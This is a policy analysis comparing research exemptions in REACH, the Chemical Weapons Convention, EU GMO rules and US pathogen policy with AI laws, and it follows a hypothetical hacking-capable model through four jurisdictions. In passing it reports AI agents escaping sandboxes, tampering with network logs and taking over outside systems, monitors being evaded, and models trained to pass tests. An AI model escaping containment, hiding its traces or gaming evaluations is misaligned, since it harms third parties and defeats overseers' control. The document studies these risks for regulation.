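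Access controls can apply to finished tools as well as to data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and ways to verify them. These checks would also cover a model whose training data nobody restricted in time. Neither approach transfers easily to hacking or automated AI research. Those abilities come largely from ordinary code and reinforcement learning, so there is no small, specialised dataset for a government to restrict.

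Where data controls can work, they would reverse the usual research exception's treatment of open access. LAION qualified partly because it gave its dataset to everyone, without checking who they were or why they wanted it. Under the biosecurity proposals, researchers would get the most hazardous data only after such a check, and publishing that data freely would break the rules.

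## How chemicals, weapons and biology law limit their research exemptions

Research in chemistry and biology could kill people long before AI research could, and the laws on it are older. A laboratory may make nerve gas or grow a lethal virus for research, but it usually has to stay below a set quantity, work somewhere the authorities know about or get permission first. The EU and Chinese exemptions for AI research have hardly any such limits. American rules on risky pathogen research depend mostly on who funds the work.

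### One tonne in EU chemicals law

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, generally requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. It also restricts some dangerous substances and allows others only with authorisation. It treats scientific research more leniently than research aimed at a product.

reachonline.eu's *Article 3* limits scientific research to work "under controlled conditions" with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Such research is exempt from registration, authorisation and restrictions, so a laboratory can use a substance that others in the EU cannot.

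The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017) explains both requirements. Conditions are controlled if the laboratory limits people's exposure to the substance and its release into the environment, for instance by letting only qualified staff handle it and by collecting the waste. The laboratory must control exposure if it knows the substance's hazards, and minimise exposure if it doesn't. The one-tonne limit covers the whole company or university that makes or imports the substance, so ten laboratories in one company can't claim a tonne each. A university that sends a sample to another institute is placing it on the market under the EU's labelling rules, and must label it if it is hazardous.

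Product-oriented research uses pilot plants or production trials to develop a process or test what a substance is good for, and it has no upper limit on quantity. Suppose a company wants to test 40 tonnes of a new solvent. Article 9 of REACH, reproduced in the UK's legislation archive as *Exemption from the general obligation to register* (2016), requires it to pay a fee and send the Agency a notification that identifies the company and the solvent, states any hazard classification, estimates the quantity and lists the customers taking part in the trial. The company may start two weeks later unless told otherwise.

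The exemption lasts five years. The Agency can require that only the listed customers' staff handle the solvent, that the public never receives any and that the company collects what is left when the exemption ends. If the research programme justifies it, the Agency can extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten for medicines and for substances that never reach the market.

A company that notifies still gets a narrower exemption than a scientist does. Notification lifts only the duty to register, according to a European Chemicals Agency summary for companies. Article 67, in the chapter of REACH titled *General issues* (2020), keeps restrictions in force for product research unless the annex that lists them exempts that research and sets a maximum quantity. By comparison, the pre-market exemption in the EU AI Act requires no notification or list of users, and it lasts as long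 as the developer keeps the model off the market and out of service.

### REACH as a guide to the AI Act

Pistillo used REACH's split between the two kinds of research to derive tests of scale and purpose for what counts as "scientific research" under Article 2(6) of the AI Act. Attempts to reverse engineer how a model computes its answers would pass both tests. For instance, OpenAI trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 while forcing most of their weights to zero, which made their inner workings easier to follow. The models were small, and the work was not aimed at improving a product.

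Pistillo regards REACH as only a starting point. REACH doesn't establish whether the scale or the purpose of research matters more. The EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research without mentioning scale, so a test of scale may not match what science generally means in EU law. A test of purpose alone would also be unclear, because pure research can end up in a product.

Under the Agency's guidance on REACH, product-oriented research on less than a tonne also counts as scientific research, so purpose matters mainly above that quantity. Applying the same rule to AI would make a small experiment in using chips more efficiently count as scientific research, although Pistillo classes such work as product-oriented. The AI Act sets no computation limit for research, so a court that borrowed from that law would have to rely on REACH's vaguer test of purpose.

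"Controlled conditions" may be the more useful idea to borrow. Pistillo suggests that they help explain why REACH regulates scientific research so lightly, since an accident in a controlled laboratory does less damage. By that reasoning, a hacking test connected to the internet through a set-up error doesn't deserve an exemption, even if its purpose is purely scientific. But Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act don't mention controlled conditions, so a regulator would have to persuade a court to read that requirement into them.

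### Nerve agents and the hundred-gram allowance

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists research among its "purposes not prohibited" (text published by India's national authority, NACWC). It strictly limits this permission for the most dangerous chemicals, those on Schedule 1, which include the nerve agents sarin and VX.

Part VI of the verification rules, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives in full, caps each country's total at one tonne at any time and lets it acquire no more than a tonne a year. Below the cap, a country may still hold only the types and quantities that research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes can justify. The rules then divide production among four kinds of site:

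| Site | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One main facility per country | Reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each, and up to 500 litres in total for those above 5 litres | State approval, declarations and inspections |
| One further facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | The same |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | The same |
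| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No declarations or inspections |

A country must describe a new facility in detail at least 180 days before it opens. Every year it declares how much of each chemical the facility made, used and had left, and what it expects to make next year. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with instruments. They check that the quantities are right and, at the smaller declared facilities, that nobody has made an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical or diverted a declared one. Riskier facilities get more intensive inspections. Countries may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members of the Convention, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

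The allowance for small laboratories covers dangerous quantities, since 100 grams of VX contains thousands of lethal doses. The negotiators presumably thought that inspecting every laboratory that needs a few milligrams of a toxin would cost a lot and find little. They also kept the allowance narrow by excluding protective work, such as testing gas masks against real agents, and by counting whatever the laboratories make towards the country's one-tonne limit.

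The schedules list the chemicals that inspectors check. The OPCW, which implements the Convention, says in its *Annex on Chemicals* that they are not a definition of chemical weapons. Novichok nerve agents were not on Schedule 1 when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but using it as a weapon was still prohibited. The member states added these agents to the schedule the following year. A new poison can therefore escape inspection for a while without becoming lawful as a weapon. By contrast, a dangerous AI project that is missing from China's list of projects needing expert review gets only the company's own ethics review.

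### Four risk classes for modified microbes

EU law on genetically modified micro-organisms has no general exemption for research. It regulates "contained use", which includes modifying, growing, storing or destroying such organisms behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The same rules apply to universities and drug companies. The EU directive covers bacteria, viruses, fungi and cells in culture. EPA Ireland's *Contained use of GMOs* notes that Irish law extends the system to modified plants and animals.

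*Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) requires whoever plans contained work to first assess its risk and assign it to one of four classes. Class 1 work poses no or negligible risk, class 2 low risk, class 3 moderate risk and class 4 high risk. A laboratory must notify the authorities before it uses its premises for contained work for the first time. After that, it can begin new class 1 projects without another notification. Class 2 work requires a notification, but can then start at once if the premises are already cleared for that class. Otherwise the laboratory must wait 45 days for any objection. Class 3 and 4 work requires written consent under Article 9. If the authority has already approved the premises for such work, it has 45 days to decide. Otherwise it has 90 days.

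The directive's exemptions depend on the organism. According to biosafety.be's *EU Regulatory Framework*, modified micro-organisms that meet defined criteria can fall outside the rules. A student may therefore need almost no paperwork to work with a harmless strain of yeast, while a professor has to wait for consent to modify a dangerous virus, even for pure research.

Laboratories classify their own work, so one that underestimates the risk faces lighter rules. The directive partly corrects this weakness by requiring laboratories to take the stricter precautions when the class is in doubt, unless they can satisfy the authority that milder ones are enough.

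### American pathogen research and federal money

US federal regulations on "select agents", a list of dangerous germs and toxins, apply to both private and public laboratories. But the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some other rules, including the main ones on gain-of-function research, cover only federally funded work. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, which may make it deadlier or more contagious.

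The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter policy within months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project could merely lead to such an outcome, a single independent body has to review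 it before an agency funds it, normally within 90 days. In an emergency, the review should take no more than 30 days.

Scientists assess their own proposals first, but each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations of no danger. If funded work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

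Earlier policies relied on lists of agents, while this one is based on whether an experiment is dangerous. ASPR's web page, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it "a single, clear standard". But some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), experts say the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, kept suspect projects paused until it had its own detailed requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The agencies' guidance was due in mid-November.

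The ban doesn't apply to privately funded research. An institution that receives federal funds for life sciences must look for dangerous work in all its laboratories and report privately funded cases every year, but it may continue that work. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, as it was under the 2024 policy, but ignoring this advice may now count against it if it later applies for federal grants or contracts. Stopping all such research would require a new statute, according to the policy's first footnote. The executive order also called for a separate strategy on work without federal funding, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training.

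NIH's ordinary biosafety rules also bind only institutions that it supports. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending these rules, which cover genetically modified material, to natural pathogens that cause human disease, but the limit would remain. Under the draft, institutions would have to report any incident at the two highest containment levels, including a potential exposure, even if no one fell ill. By contrast, three of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 require actual harm.

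Both policies are most lenient towards computational research. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to review models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. Under the 2026 policy, purely computational research is "not prohibited", even if it designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. If a university group uses a federal grant to train a model that can design more transmissible flu viruses, the ban doesn't apply until the group proposes to make one of those viruses.

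The White House has promised a group to monitor AI in biology, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with an outright ban. The policy recognises that information can be hazardous. Although a design on a computer can't infect anyone, a research group could publish its model for use in laboratories that take no federal money.

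For AI in general, funding is the least promising of these ways to control research. A condition on research grants would bind university groups but not companies that pay for their own frontier models. Government contracts would give officials more influence over those companies, but a company could decline them.

### Computation in place of tonnes

The threshold of 10^26 operations in American state laws resembles REACH's one-tonne limit. Officials can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and a very large run is difficult to hide. Adding up the computation across a company's projects, as REACH adds up quantities across a company's laboratories, would also prevent the company from avoiding a limit by dividing the work.

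The comparison is weaker for danger, because a gram of sarin will be as poisonous in ten years as it is today, but better methods let developers get more ability from the same amount of computation. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fell below 10^26 operations.

An AI equivalent of the hundred-gram allowance would be riskier still if it limited only the amount of computation a project used. Further training of a published model such as Evo 2 on human viruses takes far less computation than building the model did. A small laboratory would need more ingredients and equipment to turn 100 grams of nerve agent into a tonne, but a small AI project can start with a powerful model that someone else has trained. An allowance for small AI projects would therefore have to take account of the model they start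 from.

Chemical inspectors also rely on arithmetic that doesn't work for AI. If a facility made 800 grams of an agent, used 300 and shipped 100, it should have 400 left, and a shortfall suggests that some has gone missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a count wouldn't reveal the theft. Complying with a rule like REACH's on collecting leftovers would also prove little, because a company can show that it deleted one copy but not that no others exist. An AI inspector would have to check who had access to the weights and what left the company's network. The Convention's rules on transfers could still work for weights that only a few organisations hold, but would be pointless once anyone had published them. Before sharing unpublished weights, a developer can notify the authorities and forbid the recipient to pass them on.

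### Sandboxes in place of sealed laboratories

The contained-use rules transfer better to AI, because they depend on how dangerous the work is and where it happens. A company could notify a regulator of the environments where it tests hacking agents, as a laboratory does for its premises. It could then run routine tests without further paperwork and seek consent only for the most dangerous ones. The regulator would know where to inspect before an accident, without having to read about every experiment.

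A laboratory's approval can last for years because its walls and air filters work equally well against each new strain. But an AI model, unlike a virus, may search its sandbox for a way out, as MiniMax's M4 did, so an unchanged sandbox that held one model may not hold its successor. Approval for a sandbox would therefore have to expire or depend on the abilities of the model inside it.

Some AI tests also need a connection outside the sandbox, as the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking agents did. The closest equivalent in biology is a field trial of a genetically modified organism, which the EU regulates as a deliberate release under a separate directive with its own consent procedure. Connected AI tests would similarly need stricter conditions than tests in a closed sandbox.

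The hardest problem is that a developer must choose precautions before it knows what the model can do. A biologist who modifies a known virus can start from research on the original strain, and an AI developer can similarly start from its previous model, but that model is a poor guide if training has added a new ability. The developer discovers new abilities by testing, and several of the 2026 accidents happened during tests.

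The older laws have ways of dealing with unknown hazards. REACH's guidance requires a laboratory to minimise exposure when it doesn't know how dangerous a substance is, and the contained-use directive requires the stricter precautions in cases of doubt. The American pathogen policy requires scientists who get an unforeseen result to stop at once and report it within a day. All of these approaches could apply to a new frontier model, because none requires knowing its abilities in advance.

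The drawback is that developers would have to keep every new frontier model in strict isolation until they had tested it, including models that turned out to be harmless. This would be particularly disruptive for companies that let staff use early snapshots during training, since they would have to finish at least some dangerous-capability tests before any engineer could use the model for ordinary work.

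## One dangerous project followed through the four jurisdictions

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a language model in the spring, using 3 × 10^26 operations. In June its testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks. The model sometimes refuses to attack, so to measure its full ability they build a version that never refuses. From August the company's researchers use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The company never releases the model.

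In this example, the company has no other AI model on the market and does all of this work in the jurisdiction being considered. The table lists the duties under AI rules at each step.

| Step | EU | California and New York | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Notice to the Commission (disputed) | Published safety framework; in New York, registration first | Ethics review before work starts, if the project may pose ethical risks | None |
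| Finds the hacking ability | None, unless the model counts as on the market | Follow the framework; no incident report for an ability alone | The ethics committee's periodic checks | None |
| Builds a version without refusals | None while tests stay in the laboratory | New assessment, if the company's own criteria require one (disputed) | Outside expert review (disputed) | None |
| Uses the model for AI research | All systemic-risk duties, or none (disputed) | Manage the risks, send summaries to the state, and review before "extensive" use (disputed) | The same ethics checks; no filing | None |
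| Never releases it | No Model Report, unless internal use counts as market placement | No public transparency report; summaries continue | The Interim Measures never apply | None |

### The disputed entries

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. On its own, this duty would apply in the spring, but the company would reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes one used only for research, so it has nothing to notify. The AI Office would struggle to disprove that the model is only for research, because a model meant for release looks the same during training as one that isn't.

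The August entry matters most in the EU. On Pistillo's reading, internal use by European staff counts as placing the model on the market, so the duties to assess systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents all begin in August. These are the strictest set of duties in the table, but on the contrary reading they never begin. If the company already sold another model in the EU, the Commission could also argue that the company's existing duties cover development.

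Kwon and Casper think the EU's Code of Practice ensures that regulators hear about serious cybersecurity breaches even if a company never releases the model. That would fill part of the gap for companies that have signed the Code, but the company could refuse to report if the Act didn't cover its model.

California and New York clearly cover the August use, but they let the company decide much of what that coverage requires. Kwon and Casper point out that one assessed internal system can spawn several variants that then develop separately. The version without refusals is one such variant. If the company's criteria require new disclosures only for new abilities, it can say that removing refusals adds none. It could also say that use by thirty researchers isn't "extensive". Even so, if it has assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally, the state should receive a summary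 of that assessment within about three months.

In China, the company has to judge before training whether the project may pose ethical risks, and an ordinary language model may look harmless at that point. The committee might not check the project again for a year, and by then the researchers would have been using the model for months. Outside experts must review the project only if it counts as a highly autonomous decision-making system for settings with safety risks. A hacking agent that never refuses fits that description better than the original model does, but the company makes the initial judgment.

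### If the developer is a university

A university has a better claim than a company to the EU's scientific research exemption, as long as science is the model's only purpose. In California, a university with enough revenue could have the same duties as the company, while one with less revenue would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework. New York's original academic exemption would help the university only if it remained in the final text. In China and Britain, the outcome would be the same for a university as for a company.

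A university group would more likely download a published model and train it further for hacking. Californian law would then probably not apply, because it counts a group as a frontier developer only if the group itself uses, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A small group could therefore do the most dangerous part of the project without taking on the company's duties in either place.

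### If the company releases the model later

Suppose the company changes its mind and sells access the following March. In the EU the systemic-risk duties then apply without dispute, and a company that has signed the Code owes the AI Office a Model Report. California and New York require a public transparency report. China requires a security assessment and filing if the service could sway public opinion. In Britain the company can still decline to have the model tested.

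These duties come seven months after the researchers began using the model. Selling even a filtered version could also bring the version without refusals under EU law, because the Commission treats everything from one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that wanted to avoid this would have a reason to keep the whole model family internal.

### Does ordinary law fill the gap?

Ordinary law might make up for the empty entries, since most of it applies to research too. Suppose in July the version without refusals escapes from a test and locks a logistics firm out of its servers for three days. Nobody is hurt, but the firm loses $5 million and its customers lose more.

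The company probably hasn't committed a hacking offence, because American, British and Chinese law require intent or knowledge, and a careless test involves neither. But if an engineer notices the agent inside the firm's servers and lets it continue, somebody at the company does know. Awkwardly, a company that monitors its agents closely is more likely to gain that knowledge than one that doesn't.

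Britain can also prosecute the maker of a hacking tool before anyone uses it in an attack. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, making such a tool is a crime only if the maker intends someone to use it for an offence, but supplying one is a crime even if the supplier only believes that someone is likely to misuse it. Computer crime law is therefore also stricter about release than about development, and testers who stop a model from refusing requests so that they can measure its ability have probably done nothing illegal.

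The logistics firm could sue the company for negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but not intent. After the break-outs of 2026, the company could hardly call an escape unforeseeable. The firm's customers would find it harder to win, because American and English courts rarely award damages in negligence for lost income alone. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost trade after a gas leak drove residents out of a nearby neighbourhood.

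Victims don't have to prove carelessness under product liability law, but it often applies only once a product has been released. British producers have a defence if they never supplied the product to anyone, and Chinese producers have one if they never put it into circulation. American courts apply strict liability to businesses that sell or distribute products. The EU's new directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts first use in a commercial activity as entering service, so the August research might qualify, but the July test probably wouldn't. The directive also compensates only individuals, so the logistics firm could not use it.

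Liability mostly operates after harm. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to remove a danger before it causes harm, and China's Civil Code expressly provides for this, but a claimant would have to know that the secret model existed. The prospect of paying damages encourages care in advance, but less so when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, but doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, because the incentives "do not line up".

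Cybersecurity duties apply before any harm occurs. The EU's NIS2 directive covers research organisations rather than exempting them. It defines them as bodies, other than educational institutions, that mainly do applied research or experimental development for commercial purposes. A company devoted to developing AI may well qualify, and would then have to secure its systems and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. But the reporting duty concerns incidents that affect the company's own services, and the security measures would do more to stop a thief from copying the weights than to stop an agent from attacking someone else.

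Besides the Cybersecurity Law's duty to secure networks, rules in force in China since 2021 forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed software flaw from passing it to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. These rules would restrict what the company did with the flaws its model found, but not how it used the model to look for them.

Biological weapons law also applies from the development stage. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing biological agents that have no peaceful justification, and the United States makes it a crime to knowingly develop one as a weapon, even if nobody uses it. These rules cover organisms, toxins and means of delivery, so they don't cover this model, even if it could design a virus. However, a developer who knowingly helped someone build a weapon with it could be prosecuted.

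Export control can stop a transfer before it causes harm. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. American, British and EU control lists also cover software "specially designed or modified" to create or operate intrusion software. A general language model that is good at hacking probably falls outside this description, though a version trained further for attacks comes closer to meeting it. Either way, a company needs no export licence if it keeps the model in the country and does not give foreigners access to controlled technology.

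The claim that there is no real gap is therefore partly right about July, because the company could be liable for a careless test and in some places must protect its systems beforehand. But it is wrong about August, because using a model to speed up AI research doesn't involve a break-in, a cross-border transfer or an identifiable injured person who could sue. Only the state laws, China's ethics rules and the broad reading of the EU Act address it.

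### Anthropic's safety framework

Companies also regulate themselves through published safety frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. Anthropic once made an unusually firm promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and it would have to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

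Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. The news site Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

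Anthropic still promises to delay work on a highly capable model in two situations: when it clearly has a significant lead, and when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk but Anthropic has not matched them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to continue is greatest. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it supports binding every developer by law. In the policy, Anthropic itself favours having third parties govern all the relevant developers.

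The policy does cover internal models. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Publication gives outsiders more information than California's confidential summaries do. However, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, and staff may already be using the model by then.

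In June, hacking ability alone would not require a company with the same policy to produce such an analysis, because the policy's four capability thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in this policy might not violate the California law.

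The research threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely. In July it clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was also a doubling, so the company may be close to the threshold. Crossing it requires outside review only if Anthropic has redacted information important for judging the risk.

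Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that misalignment that is known to the company or appears only in particular contexts is less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use. A law that applies only from release therefore misses the setting that Anthropic considers more dangerous for this risk. The report also describes a review before internal deployment.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports further steps that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve future models' capabilities, and it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Both steps affect the stage that the law covers least. The waiting period is experimental, and a company following it could start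 the August research on the 15th day after training.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause protects the public from misuse, but if internal use continues, it lengthens the period in which only the company has the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time. Anthropic's policy page, updated two days later, still listed the July version as the latest.

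### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside reviewers

OpenAI's framework would be more relevant in June. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" ability, and also during development for those with "Critical" ability. It also covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The imaginary company's model seems similar.

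Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. Neither of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face had been classed that way, so the threshold was too high to prevent that accident. In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans in August to secure research environments and monitor more of the models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

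By November OpenAI had organised its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. It is less clear who will check that this happens. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

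In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced ability in AI research. It now reviews a "safety case" for these deployments, as it does before the public launch of models that reach certain thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The review would cover the August use if the model was capable enough at AI research and Google considered the deployment large-scale, but hacking ability alone would not trigger it for an internal model.

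Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in how companies carry out such policies. A METR researcher, for example, got past Anthropic's monitors. Kwon and Casper criticise the EU's Code for letting companies define their own risk levels. A company could describe its offices as a low-risk environment and use weaker safeguards there.

The US government has encouraged these policies without making them compulsory. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The trade news site PPC Land reports that an executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary review of advanced models before release. A company that never plans to release its model has no obvious point at which to ask for that review.

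## How to word an exemption without opening a loophole

An exemption for AI research should cover a doctoral student but not the imaginary company that used its hacking model to build the next one. No single phrase can do this, because any wording strict enough to stop a company from passing off ordinary work as research will also exclude some honest researchers. Legislators therefore have to combine several phrases.

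### Purpose or use?

Under the EU AI Act's "sole purpose" test, a company can't exempt its general coding agent just because scientists use it, but a university group with an industrial partner can also lose the exemption. Wernick and Meding observe that researchers, particularly in such partnerships, find it hard to foresee when their work will change from science to product development.

Purpose is also hard to check, because a company can describe almost anything its engineers do as research. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend instead on what a system does. A regulator would ask whether the organisation relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This test would cover an agent that writes training code for its successor, even if the company calls it research, because the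 company relies on the agent for consequential work.

AI models used as scientific instruments need separate treatment. A biology institute may rely on a protein model every day, and a test based only on function would remove the protection it has under the "sole purpose" wording. One solution is to exempt both the study of a model and its use in science, but not its use to develop powerful AI models. That use is excluded because a model that helps to build stronger models can add to every other danger, though AI researchers may reasonably object that their field is a science too.

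Strict wording would discourage academic work most by restricting publication, a complaint Wernick and Meding make about the AI Act. Exempting every upload would be too broad, since a company could release a product and call it a paper. A law could instead let people publish models below a danger threshold and place the duties on anyone who puts those models to practical use, including the original developer.

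### A condition that lapses when a model gets out

A containment condition exempts a test only while the model stays where its developer put it. This stops a company from treating an attack on someone else's servers as part of its research. If the condition counted any contact with an outside system as leaving, a test would lose its exemption as soon as the model loaded a web page. Counting only "unauthorised access" is too narrow, because it might not cover the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, which may have been open for anyone to post on.

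A better wording would cover any break-in, and any change to an outside system that the developer's written plan doesn't name. The plan would have to list systems individually, since naming "the internet" would permit changes to any online system. Inspectors could compare the plan with network logs, provided the model can't tamper with them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with theirs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests requiring isolated environments for certain tests, such as networks with no outside connection.

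A company that would lose its exemption by reporting an escape has a reason to keep quiet, so the penalty should depend on how quickly it reports. A developer could regain the exemption within days if it reported promptly and fixed the fault, but would need the regulator's consent if outsiders discovered the escape. Honest mistakes would then carry a small penalty. For example, if an agent posted a question on a programming forum that its plan didn't list, the developer would lose the exemption only until it explained what happened.

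Restoring the developer's duties doesn't stop a model that is already attacking someone. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials could use such a power quickly only if they already knew whose model it was, which is one reason to require notification before an emergency.

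An exemption from safety duties should also leave liability for harm unchanged. European politicians have returned to the question of liability since the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. In the Tech Policy Press podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk and Brando Benifei discuss who should be responsible for harm, including harm during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president are divided. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for products, but a victim of a laboratory accident needs a liability rule that doesn't depend on a sale.

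### Ceilings on computation and ability

Legislators can limit an exemption to smaller models by setting a ceiling on computation. This is easy to apply and keeps nearly all university work exempt, but it would deny the exemption to an enormous, harmless weather model and allow it for a small model that someone has trained further on dangerous material.

An exemption that ends when a model reaches a set level of ability matches the danger more closely. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026 would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Kwon and Casper's examples of abilities that could trigger a new assessment include sophisticated deception, acting autonomously beyond set limits, and advanced skill in biology or chemistry.

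But someone has to discover the ability, so developers would have a reason not to look for it. Kwon and Casper also warn that companies could train models to pass the tests. The words "has reason to believe" help with deliberate ignorance. A developer whose last model could break into banks, for example, can hardly claim to know nothing about the abilities of a stronger one. A computation ceiling is a useful backstop because it applies even if the developer has tested nothing.

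Chan and colleagues think the strictest reporting and auditing are most warranted for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a meaningful threshold of it. A rule for companies "at the frontier" would keep up with progress without amendment, but it would not cover a company a year behind, even if its model was as dangerous as the previous year's frontier model. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but needs regular updating. Singer and colleagues warn more generally that rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society vulnerable. Letting a regulator adjust the threshold within limits set by statute would reduce both risks.

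### Duties that survive the exemption

The EU's scientific research exemption lifts the whole AI Act. A narrower exemption could lift only the heavy duties, such as full risk assessments and technical documentation, and still require companies to secure the model and its test environment, notify the regulator that a dangerous model exists, and report incidents. A company could then not keep a dangerous model secret from the regulator by calling it research.

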